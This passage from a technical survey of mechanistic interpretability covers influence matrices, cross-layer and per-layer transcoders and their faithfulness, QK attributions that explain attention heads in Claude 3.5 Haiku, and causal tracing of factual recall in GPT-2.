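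$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

$A$ contains all paths of one step, and $A^2$ all paths of two steps. Here $A^2$ has a single nonzero entry, 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, for the path from the embedding through the feature to the logit. There are no longer paths, so the influence matrix is

$$B = A + A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0.75 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

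For larger graphs, the sum $B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots$ equals $(I - A)^{-1} - I$, which a computer can calculate without listing the paths. The bottom row of $B$ gives each node's influence on the logit: 1 for the embedding and 0.75 for the feature. A quarter of the embedding's influence reaches the logit in one step and three quarters in two, so the average path length is 1.75.

Suppose the transcoder's reconstruction is imperfect, and an error node from an earlier layer also contributes 2 to the feature. The embedding and the error node now each account for 0.5 of the feature's input. The embedding's influence on the logit falls to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625, and the error node has the remaining 0.375. The graph's replacement score is the share of influence that starts at embeddings, here 0.625. A second measure, completeness, gives partial credit by measuring how much of each important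 node's input comes from sources other than error nodes.

Pruning ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones as long as their combined influence is no more than 80% of the total. In the example, the feature (0.75) and the embedding (0.625) together account for 79% of the total influence of 1.75, so they stay. Adding the error node would bring the share to 100%, so pruning removes it. A second pass does the same for edges, with a threshold of 98%. Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges.

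Influence measures the size of an effect but not its direction. The embedding's direct edge in the example lowers the logit, yet it accounts for 0.25 of the influence. For the same reason, two large inputs that cancel each other can each get a larger share of the influence than a smaller input that determines the outcome.

### How well the graphs match the model

The hardest test removes the error nodes, unfreezes attention and runs the model with the transcoder in place of every MLP layer. With their largest transcoder for the research model, Ameisen and colleagues found that the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. They tested only tokens that the model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excluded easy predictions. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) found 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters on prompts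 from a memory task. The difference in prompts explains at least as much of the gap between these figures as the difference in transcoders.

For graphs with error nodes, Ameisen and colleagues compared the two kinds of transcoder, with 10 million features each. Each pair of figures accompanies example graphs of a single prompt:

| | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |
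| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The completeness scores are almost the same, so a typical node is explained about equally well in both kinds of graph. Replacement scores differ much more because a trace has to avoid error nodes at every step, and paths in per-layer graphs have more steps. If 80% of each node's input is explained, about 0.8² = 64% of the influence remains after two steps and 0.8⁴ = 41% after four. Part of the cross-layer advantage therefore comes from shorter paths.

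Later work found smaller differences between cross-layer and per-layer transcoders. A joint report by researchers from five organisations, led by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, found that cross-layer transcoders gave better replacement scores on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, but per-layer ones were not dramatically worse. In image classifiers, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that the two types behaved much alike. Both stayed close to the original model when they replaced only late layers, and both got worse when they replaced all layers at every position. *CLT-Forge* reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, but its models and prompts differ from those of Ameisen and colleagues, so the higher scores don't show that the method has improved.

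Imitating each layer more accurately doesn't always produce a better graph. In the joint report, adding a linear shortcut to per-layer transcoders reduced their reconstruction error but not the influence of the error nodes. Fine-tuning a set of GPT-2 transcoders to match the model's final output reduced the divergence from the model from 0.33 to 0.20, but also lowered the replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705.

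Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the graph's edges predict what happens in the real model. On 20 prompts, they removed every feature in the graph, one at a time, and recorded how much each later feature changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence in the graph was 0.72. This is good evidence that the graphs find the right features, but the comparison used absolute sizes, so it didn't test whether effects went in the predicted direction. Also, with attention frozen, the test will almost always confirm a direct edge, because the edge is itself a calculation of what one feature adds to another. The test is therefore informative mainly for chains, in which A changes B and B then changes C.

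The method is weakest on chains, so a single edge in a graph is more trustworthy than a path with many steps. In another test, the researchers made the same small change to the real model and to the local replacement model and followed its effects through later layers. After one layer, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences then compounded from layer to layer, and the error in the effect's size grew faster than the error in its direction.

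Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitals, which it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal. The joint report also found that in many cases error nodes were too common for tracing to work. Graphs also include only active features. For example, known names switch off Haiku's "can't answer" features, so an ordinary graph of a correct answer wouldn't show them.

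Transcoder features can be checked against earlier results on the greater-than circuit in GPT-2. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 and built a graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Many of the influential features promoted larger numbers, and the researchers found them without designing any patching experiments. But the features were less tidy than the neurons identified by path patching. One affected the answer only when the start year ended in 11. Another promoted large numbers in general, so it would support 62 even after a start year of 90. Some had no obvious connection to the task, such as one that promoted even numbers after odd ones. The researchers chose the features from a single prompt, and they suggest that combining several prompts might give a cleaner circuit.

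Narrow features may also be a product of the method. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry, but attribution graphs of addition show lookup features instead. The joint report describes this as transcoders "shattering" a geometric structure. Training rewards transcoders for producing the right output on each prompt, not for preserving the overall arrangement of the numbers.

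### Do cross-layer transcoders skip real steps?

A cross-layer transcoder replaces seven Copenhagen features with one, which is helpful if the seven only repeat the same information. But Ameisen and colleagues noticed that in the per-layer graph for that prompt, features for Copenhagen and Denmark also reinforced each other, and the cross-layer graph did not show this. If the same reinforcement happens in the model itself, the simpler graph is wrong about how the model reaches its answer.

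*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) argues that this is a systematic fault. It starts with a model whose weights the researchers set by hand to compute

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d),$$

where each input is 1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

$$\text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \quad \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1).$$

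If $a$ and $b$ differ, one of the first two neurons outputs 1, and if $c$ and $d$ differ, one of the other two outputs 1. The second layer has one neuron, which adds the four outputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. It outputs 1 only if both pairs differ. The second layer depends entirely on the first, so cutting the link between them breaks the model.

The researchers then trained both kinds of transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. The per-layer version recovered the two steps. The cross-layer version also reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly, but when the pressure to keep few features active was strong enough, its second-layer features were never active. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the second layer's answer directly, so a graph built from this transcoder would show the inputs determining the answer in a single step.

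The loss function penalizes this shortcut only lightly. Ignoring the tanh and the constants, a feature with an activation of 1 and one decoder vector of length 1 has a penalty of 1. A second decoder vector of length 1, for a later layer, raises the joint length to √2 and so adds only about 0.41 to the penalty, while a separate feature in the later layer would add 1. The tanh reduces the added penalty further, because once a feature's penalty is near the maximum, more decoder vectors barely increase it.

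#### Evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma 2

If the argument is right, cross-layer transcoders should have unusually many active features in early layers. In GPT-2, the first layer often had more than three times as many as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained jointly on the same data had roughly equal numbers across layers. In the joint report, however, the number of active features generally rose through the model and dropped sharply only in the last few layers. The concentration in early layers may therefore depend on how a group trains its transcoders.

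In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers measured how much each layer's features contributed to the support for the top token. With per-layer transcoders, the layers contributed about equally. With a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of the support came from the first two layers. This fits both the objection and the intended use of cross-layer features, because a feature that correctly replaces a long chain of copies would also move credit to the layer where the chain begins. Different groups had also trained the two sets of transcoders.

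The most concrete case is the MIT licence, a standard software licence that Gemma 2 2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". In the per-layer graph, two groups of late features together determine the word. One promotes any form of "sell", and the other promotes present-tense verbs in lists. In this graph, the model appears to combine general knowledge of grammar with memory of the particular verb. The cross-layer graph also has features that promote "sell", but they connect mostly to features in the first two layers that respond to particular tokens or to nearly everything, so the prediction looks like pure memorisation.

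The researchers found no counterpart to the verb features in the cross-layer transcoder, so they tested whether the features were real. The features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling", with a similar effect on an invented licence that the model can't have memorised. This is strong evidence that the features' direction affects verb forms in Gemma, and that the cross-layer graph leaves out something useful. It doesn't show which account of the memorised sentence is right, since no one knows the true circuit. The researchers acknowledge that the per-layer graph could contain intermediate steps that the model doesn't use.

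#### Replies and remedies

One commenter argued that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the toy model on values other than 1 and −1. For example, a lookup table could use four units of the form $\text{ReLU}(a - b + c - d - 3)$, one for each combination of signs that makes the expression true. Their sum is right for all 16 inputs made up of 1s and −1s. But when $a = 2$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 1$, the real model's first neuron outputs 2 and its final neuron outputs 1, while every unit in the lookup table outputs 0.

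The researchers replied that two circuits can also agree on every input and still work differently, as two methods of multiplication do. That is true, but the commenter's test is more useful for most practical purposes because it identifies a measurable consequence of the disagreement.

A second commenter thought the licence case showed only that one transcoder had missed one feature. The researchers answered that missing middle-layer features is the problem, and that training on this loss encourages it. Their evidence for a general tendency in language models so far comes only from GPT-2 and Gemma 2.

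They propose several remedies:

- **Penalise each decoder vector separately.** Writing to five layers would then cost five times as much as writing to one.
- **Limit the range.** If a feature could write only to the next five layers or so, it couldn't jump over most of the model. In an 80-layer model, this would also cut the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400.
- **Discourage uneven layers.** Training could penalise large differences in the number of active features, although this might force features into layers that do little.
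- **Reward agreement with the model's neurons.** A feature's activation would have to track something that is active at the same layer.

Hansen had already tried the first remedy on Qwen 3 models and saw little change in how active features were spread over the layers. This counts against the idea that the joint length is the main cause. However, Hansen kept the tanh, and once it levels off, extra decoders still add almost nothing to the penalty. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out the broader argument about the penalty.

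Switching to per-layer transcoders avoids this shortcut but doesn't guarantee a faithful graph. A note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread shows that even for a one-layer model that computes absolute values with two ReLU neurons, a transcoder can match the output by a different mechanism. Building both kinds of graph is a sensible precaution. Where the cross-layer graph shows one step and the per-layer graph shows two, a researcher can cut the link between the two layers in the real model and check whether the behaviour persists.

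### Neurons reconsidered

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, October 2026) showed that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons, although the case for transcoders assumed that neurons are poor units of analysis. They examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and counted a feature as a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder vectors both closely matched those of the same neuron. In the later layers, these features typically accounted for about half or more of all feature activations. For the Gemma 3 models, the share rose from 58% at 1 billion parameters to 83% at 27 billion.

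Neuron features were also the most reproducible. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With 32,000 features, about 94% of neuron features had a close match in the other transcoder, compared with about 9% of other features. A feature that appears in one training run but not the next may still describe something real, but it is harder to argue that the model itself uses that feature.

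They also built a substitute for the MLP layers from only the most active neurons for each token. It worked badly on its own, as Ameisen and colleagues had found. Adding one trained linear map per layer brought its predictions closer to the original model's than the transcoders' predictions were, even though it reproduced the layers' outputs less accurately. Some of what transcoders learn therefore seems to improve the reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour.

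Transcoders are still useful. Neuron features were rare in the first half of the models. At their highest activations, neurons are about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but at lower activations they are harder. Transcoders were also much better at capturing very specific concepts. For common two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature responded to the phrase itself in 76% of cases, while the best-matching neuron almost never did. Attribution graphs made from neurons had lower replacement scores than those made from one widely used family of transcoders, but not lower than those from every type. For late layers, the neuron circuits of Arora and colleagues now look like a reasonable first choice that needs much less compute.

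Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, replace neither the neurons nor the layers. They split each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces,

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top},$$

where each piece reads one direction and writes one direction. Training looks for pieces such that only a few are needed on any input, and the rest can be removed in any combination without changing the output. To enforce this, an adversarial procedure searches for the combinations that do the most damage. The pieces are parts of the model's own weights, so there is no separate network that could reach the same answer by another route, and the method applies to attention as well as MLP layers. It achieved a better balance of accuracy and sparsity than either type of transcoder. So far, the evidence comes from a four-layer model with 67 million parameters.

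### Graphs that start from a concept

Ordinary attribution graphs explain an output token, but a model can also represent a concept that doesn't appear in its output. If a prompt quotes a toxic message in a harassment report, the model may represent the toxicity and still continue with a neutral word. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) instead traces back from a linear probe, a direction in the residual stream that indicates whether a concept is present. The edges work as before, with the probe's score in place of the logit.

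For toxicity in Gemma 2 2B, removing the features that appeared only in the probe's graph lowered the average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing those that appeared only in the token's graph changed the next token on every prompt and barely moved the score. The two effects were less separate for truthfulness, where removing the probe-only features also changed the next token in a quarter of cases. In Llama 3.2 1B, removing the probe-only features had almost no effect on the truthfulness score.

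## Explaining why attention moves information where it does

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph for this prompt has a strong edge from features on the first "Sally" to the "Sally" logit. That edge is correct but explains very little. It doesn't show why the model copied "Sally" rather than "visiting" or "sad", because the graph treats the attention weights as frozen and leaves out whatever produced them.

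The graph also doesn't show which heads copied the information, because an edge between features at two positions is a sum over every head, and every chain of heads, that could carry the signal. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) fills both gaps with QK attributions, which explain a head's attention score, and head loadings, which give each head's share of an edge.

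### Attention scores as sums over feature pairs

Before the softmax, an attention score multiplies the stream at the query position by the stream at the key position, with $W_{QK}$ in between. If each stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features. Kamath and colleagues get the features from sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream at each layer:

$$x_q = \sum_m a_m d_m + b + \epsilon_q, \qquad x_k = \sum_n a'_n d_n + b + \epsilon_k.$$

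Here $d_m$ is a feature's direction, $a_m$ and $a'_n$ are activations at the two positions, $b$ is the autoencoder's bias, and $\epsilon$ is whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Substituting both sums into the score gives

$$\text{score}_{qk} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \Big( \sum_m \sum_n a_m\, a'_n\; d_m^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_n + \text{terms with } b \text{ or } \epsilon \Big).$$

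The product $d_m^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_n$ is a virtual weight between two features, and it doesn't depend on the prompt. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) used feature pairs to explain attention scores, and Kamath and colleagues later connected the pairs to the edges of attribution graphs.

In a variant of the first prompt, the aunt is called Mary Sue and the text ends after the second "Aunt Mary". Haiku continues it with "Sue". Suppose two features are active at the final "Mary" and two at "Sue". The numbers below are invented, and the virtual weights already include the division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$.

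| Query feature at "Mary" | Key feature "token after *Mary*" (activation 1.5) | Key feature "name of an aunt or uncle" (activation 2) |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (activation 2) | 2 × 1.5 × 1.0 = 3.0 | 2 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.2 |
| "Name of an aunt or uncle" (activation 1) | 1 × 1.5 × (−0.2) = −0.3 | 1 × 2 × 1.0 = 2.0 |

The score is 3.0 + 0.2 − 0.3 + 2.0 = 4.9. Nearly all of it comes from two pairs, each a separate reason for attending to "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found this pattern in Haiku, where both matching pairs contributed strongly and the mixed pairs did not. Other terms also contributed, including a constant on the query side that favours names in general.

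The query feature "Mary" and the key feature "token after *Mary*" jointly contribute 3.0 to the attention score, so this amount can't be credited to either feature alone. Removing "Mary" from the query lowers the score by 3.2, and removing "token after *Mary*" from the key lowers it by 2.7, but both reductions include the same 3.0.

### Assigning an edge to heads

To use these scores, a researcher first has to know which heads matter for a given edge. Let a source feature $s$ at position $p_s$ connect to a target feature $t$ at position $p_t$ in the next layer. The loading of head $h$ on that edge is

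$$a_s\, a_t\, \big(v_t^{\top} W_{OV}^h\, v_s\big)\, A^h_{p_t p_s},$$

where $v_s$ and $v_t$ are the features' directions and $A^h_{p_t p_s}$ is the head's attention weight from the target position to the source position. Suppose $a_s = 2$ and $a_t = 1$. Head A has a middle term of 0.5 and an attention weight of 0.9, so its loading is 0.9. Head B has a middle term of 1.0 but an attention weight of only 0.05, so its loading is 0.1. Head A therefore carries 90% of the edge, although head B's OV circuit suits the two features better.

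The formula works because the features are one layer apart. In a transcoder graph, an edge can span many layers, and at each layer the signal can pass through any head or skip them all. With 12 heads per layer, there are 13 routes across one layer, 13⁵ (about 370,000) across five and 13¹⁰ (about 140 billion) across ten. The number of routes also grows exponentially in cross-layer transcoders, because their features also interact through chains of heads.

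Kamath and colleagues tried three ways of cutting these chains so that each edge passes through at most one head at a time:

| Method | Why it removes chains of heads | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-token transcoders in place of attention layers | Each feature moves through one fixed mixture of a layer's heads | Errors build up over layers |
| Sparse autoencoders on each attention layer's output, combined with MLP transcoders | Every attention output passes through nodes in the graph | Errors build up over layers |
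| Sparse autoencoders on the whole stream at every layer | Edges connect only neighbouring layers | Steps through MLP layers are no longer linear |

They chose the third because accumulated errors in the first two left graphs dominated by error nodes. However, the third gives a worse account of the MLP layers. With transcoders, one feature's effect on another through the stream is its activation times a weight that is the same on every prompt. With autoencoders on the stream, the edge through an MLP layer is a gradient that depends on which memories are active. The edge may therefore be valid only for that prompt, and it doesn't show which memories contributed to the effect. For a behaviour that depends on both attention and MLP layers, it makes sense to build a transcoder graph as well.

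Draye and colleagues avoid cutting the chains. They compute an edge's total strength, block one head, and compute it again:

$$\text{share of head } h = \text{total over all paths} - \text{total over paths that avoid } h.$$

This keeps the transcoders, but a chain through two heads counts towards both shares, and the result doesn't show the order of the heads in the chain. It is also slow. One graph took several hours in ordinary GPT-2, but only minutes in a sparse version retrained to use few attention links, because a closed link has a share of exactly zero. Over ten graphs, accounting for 90% of an edge took on average 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse version than in ordinary GPT-2.

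### Why Haiku attends to "Sally"

On the Aunt Sally prompt, a small set of heads carried the edges from the first "Sally" to the answer. Their QK attributions combined two effects, one favoring attention to names of any kind and the other favoring attention to names of aunts and uncles.

To test this, Kamath and colleagues selected the heads with high loadings, roughly 3–10% of all heads. They scaled the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only inside those heads' QK circuits. The OV circuits still received the unaltered features, so the heads could still copy "Sally" if they attended to it. As the features were reduced, the model stopped answering "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. This is good evidence that the features help determine where the heads attend, separately from what they copy.

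The token "Sally" doesn't by itself indicate an aunt, so an earlier step had to add that information at its position. Edges from the first "Aunt" to "Sally" mostly connected an "Aunt" feature to a feature for "the last token was Aunt", and one group of heads carried nearly all the strong edges. In these heads, "first name" features on the query side matched features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr." on the key side.

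These results support the usual account of an induction circuit, in which an earlier head writes information that a later head uses in its keys. In Haiku, the first step depends at least partly on the content of the two tokens, whereas in the simplest version the first head just attends one position back. Kamath and colleagues did not analyse positional information, which presumably matters too, for example when a text mentions several aunts.

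In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found induction heads in Haiku that match on much looser properties. One attends from "gleam" at the end of a line of verse to the line break after "dream". The main query feature represents an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the main key feature represents a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break, as an ordinary induction head would.

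Features can also explain attention that makes no sense from the tokens alone. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". The strongest pair matched a query feature for Ivory Coast with a key feature for Zambia. Luger and colleagues found that an earlier head had attended from that "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written Zambian features at the position of "a". When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the later head's attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. Controlled sentences showed the same preference for mismatched places. In 185 lists that wrongly placed five cities in one country when one of them was foreign, the country's name attended most to the foreign city 98% of the time.

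### Choosing the right option in a multiple-choice question

Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku what year the Second World War ended and offered (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The original attribution graph ran from "B" in the list to "B" in the answer but did not show how the model picked that option. They had guessed that a "correct answer" feature on "1945" attracts attention from the end of the prompt, but they could not test this using graphs with frozen attention.

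The QK attributions supported this hypothesis. In the heads that carried the answer, "correct answer" features on the key side interacted with a query-side feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. They also interacted with a constant query-side term, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and more strongly in a multiple-choice question. The researchers then intervened on the key side, suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B's tokens and adding them to those of option A or C. They report that these interventions validated the mechanism.

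The origin of the "correct answer" features is less clear. They seem to combine a feature for 1945 as the year the war ended with features for the end of the war in the question. But error nodes obscured the inputs from other positions, so the trace stopped before the step where the model retrieves or checks the fact.

Luger and colleagues later examined one of these "answer selection" heads on ordinary text. None of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It was also active in a sentiment classification task and in a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, key features marked some content as relevant, and query features indicated that the model was about to produce matching content. The "correct answer" feature was nearly orthogonal to other such markers in the residual stream, but the head's key weights mapped them close together. Their best guess is that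 the head does one general job, but they looked at only a handful of examples and couldn't describe the job precisely enough to test it. The multiple-choice result correctly describes what the head does on that prompt, but "answer selection" is too narrow a name for the head.

### Checking whether a banana is yellow

Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to first retrieve the colour of a banana and then compare it with the stated colour, but they found no clear evidence of this.

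Tracing back from "Yes" led to a feature for plausible properties of things, and tracing back from "No" led to a feature for discordant statements. Both received strong input from features on "banana", but those inputs didn't explain why one prompt produced "plausible" and the other "discordant". The difference was in which heads carried the edges, with "concordance heads" carrying them in the yellow case and "discordance heads" in the red case.

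In both groups, colour features on the query side interacted with banana features on the key side, but with opposite signs:

| Pair | Score of concordance heads | Score of discordance heads |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow and banana | Raised | Lowered |
| Red and banana | Lowered | Raised |

The comparison therefore happens inside the QK circuits, so a graph with frozen attention would leave it out entirely. The concordance heads attend to "banana" if the colour fits, and their OV circuits write "plausible property", while the discordance heads attend there if it doesn't and write "discordant statement".

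On the yellow prompt, the researchers strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one only in the query input of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more to it, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of a single head also flipped the answer, but turning a "No" into a "Yes" took a larger change. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, while one discordance head is enough to signal an error.

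The same heads seemed to check "18+5=23". A query feature for numbers separated by intervals of 5 interacted with the feature for "5", raising the concordance heads' scores. Again, there was no clear sign that the model first calculated 23. These experiments show that the heads can determine the answer by comparing features directly, but they don't rule out a separate calculation elsewhere, especially since parts of such graphs end in error nodes.

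### Heads that produce opposites

Researchers at Anthropic had also guessed that Haiku forms antonyms with "opposite heads", which turn features for "small" into features for "large". For a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit", Kamath and colleagues found a limited group of heads carrying the edges between these features. When they suppressed "opposite" features on the query side, the model began to predict "petit" or synonyms such as "faible". Suppressing "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but weaker effect. The hypothesis was therefore broadly right, and the experiments also showed that the query helps activate the heads.

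Draye and colleagues studied the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is" in GPT-2. In the sparse model, five heads accounted for 80% of the edge from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty in the ordinary model. Their result only loosely matches the one for Haiku, though they describe the two as agreeing. The "opposite" features acted mainly on the keys in sparse GPT-2 but on the query in Haiku.

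### Competition between positions

QK attribution explains the score at one position, but a head's attention weight there also depends on the scores at all the other positions. In the "Mary Sue" example, "Sue" scored 4.9. If there were only one other position, "Sue" would get 88% of the attention if that position scored 2.9 and 12% if it scored 6.9, even though the table of feature pairs for "Sue" would be the same in both cases. A feature pair that adds the same amount to the score at every position has no effect on the attention weights, however large that amount is.

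A researcher can also compute attributions for the rival positions, including negative attributions, but Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way of finding the important rivals. A head could follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" just by giving A a higher score. Luger and colleagues note that looking at one pair of positions at a time would never reveal such a rule.

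Attributions on a few examples also don't show where a behaviour stops. Haiku's tokenizer splits "1776" into "1" and "776", and one early head attends from the second token to the first. The attributions suggested that it would do this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tested each year, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

### Position and computations shared between heads

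In models that rotate queries and keys, the weight between two features also changes with the distance between them. Bushnaq and colleagues include this explicitly when they expand the score into their weight-matrix pieces, with reading directions $V_c$ and writing directions $U_c$. For a query and a key that are $\tau$ positions apart, the score of each head, before scaling, becomes

$$\text{score} = \sum_{c,\,c'} (x_q \cdot V_c)\,\big(U_c^{\top} R_\tau\, U'_{c'}\big)\,(V'_{c'} \cdot x_k),$$

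where $R_\tau$ is the rotation for that distance, and the primed vectors belong to the key matrix.

In one layer of a four-layer model, a single pair of pieces, one from the query and one from the key, produced most of the attention to recent tokens. Each piece mattered on more than 96% of tokens, and their interaction was strongest at short distances. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended there strongly, while removing other query pieces made no visible difference. The same query piece also interacted with a key piece that responded to punctuation and line breaks, and that interaction was strongest at longer distances. The computation behind the one head that looks like an ordinary previous-token head also runs through most of the layer's other heads.

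If computations often cross heads in this way, explaining heads one at a time will miss part of the computation. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues found indirect evidence in *Progress on Attention* that computations do often cross heads. When they forced each feature of a multi-token transcoder to use a single head, the transcoder typically needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. However, Luger and colleagues say they still have no confirmed example, in a real language model, of a behaviour that is hard to interpret in each head but clear in several together.

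### Compensation by other heads

Kamath and colleagues had to alter many heads at once on the Aunt Sally prompt. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head starts attending to it, as in other cases of self-repair. When they froze the attention patterns of all the heads they weren't altering, they could get the same effect by altering fewer than half as many heads. A small effect from changing one head's attention is therefore weak evidence that its QK attribution is wrong.

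### Replacing attention layers with features

An MLP transcoder works well partly because it has the same form as the layer it replaces. Researchers have not found an equally natural replacement for an attention head, because a head reads and writes many directions and also determines which positions information moves between.

Multi-token transcoders offer a partial explanation. An encoder computes a feature's activation at the source position, a learned mixture of the original heads' attention patterns moves it to the destination, and a decoder writes it there. Jermyn and colleagues found many interpretable features this way, including one that attends to surprising items in a list. But the patterns come from the original model, so the method doesn't explain how they form. Jermyn and colleagues also tried to rebuild the patterns from matched pairs of query and key features, each a single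 direction. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more features did not improve accuracy.

Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, learns new QK circuits, each shared by a group of features. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) combined it with transcoders to replace all the layers of a two-layer transformer, and recovered an induction circuit with its main query–key pairs. Luger and colleagues point out the drawback that each Lorsa feature writes only one direction, so a single behaviour such as copying takes many features. The QK circuits also remain complicated.

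The method is now available for a larger open model. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring model features, could generate graphs of Qwen3-1.7B with both transcoder and Lorsa nodes. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University built the replacement model, according to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*. Selecting an attention node shows the feature pairs that contributed most to its attention. The HeadVis interface is also open, but users who want live attributions for their own model have to build the software to compute them.

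### Finding query–key features without an autoencoder

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a property the researcher chooses. They collect queries $q$ with keys $k$ that match on that property and keys that don't, keep everything else as similar as possible, and compute

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q k^{\top} \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[q k^{\top} \mid \text{no match}].$$

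The main directions of this matrix show where the head represents the property in its queries and keys.

The researchers tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B with prompts that put nine objects in nine boxes and asked which box held, for example, the jam. In heads that attended to the correct box, two or three directions represented the object's place in the order, and usually nine or ten represented its identity. The researchers then swapped these parts of the keys between the correct box and another one. Swapping either part moved some of the attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random directions had a negligible effect.

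The method also splits each score exactly into a part due to order, a part due to identity and a remainder, which shows how much of the score is still unexplained. However, if the two sets of directions overlap, the split depends on which set the researcher removes first. The method finds only properties that someone has thought to look for. In small test models, it stopped recovering the right number of directions when the head had too few dimensions to keep the properties separate.

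## A fact traced from the subject to the answer

When a model completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", the answer could come from MLP layers at "Music", from attention heads that carry information from "Music" to "by", or from MLP layers at "by". Early research pointed to the MLP layers at "Music". Later studies found that all three contribute, in proportions that depend on the model and the test.

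### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, searched for the place where GPT-2 recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, takes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and runs the model three times:

1. Run the prompt normally and save every activation. The model answers "Seattle".
2. Add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" and run the model again. It usually loses the answer.
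3. Keep the noise, but restore one saved activation at one position and layer. Let everything after it recompute.

The activation's effect is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second. The method is a form of denoising, so it finds activations that are enough to restore the answer.

Across 1,000 facts in the 48-block GPT-2, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring only attention outputs recovered 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

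In a second test, Meng and colleagues restored the stream at the subject's last token but held the MLP outputs there at their noisy values. Restoring one of the lowest layers then had almost no effect, while restoring a higher layer helped nearly as much as before. The MLP layers in between must therefore process the subject's name in a way the answer depends on. Holding the attention outputs at their noisy values had a much smaller effect.

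That comparison is not entirely fair to attention, because causal tracing restores only one position. An MLP layer at "Needle" reads only the restored vector. A head at "Needle" also reads "Space", which is still noisy, so its output is already partly wrong and holding it at its noisy value changes less.

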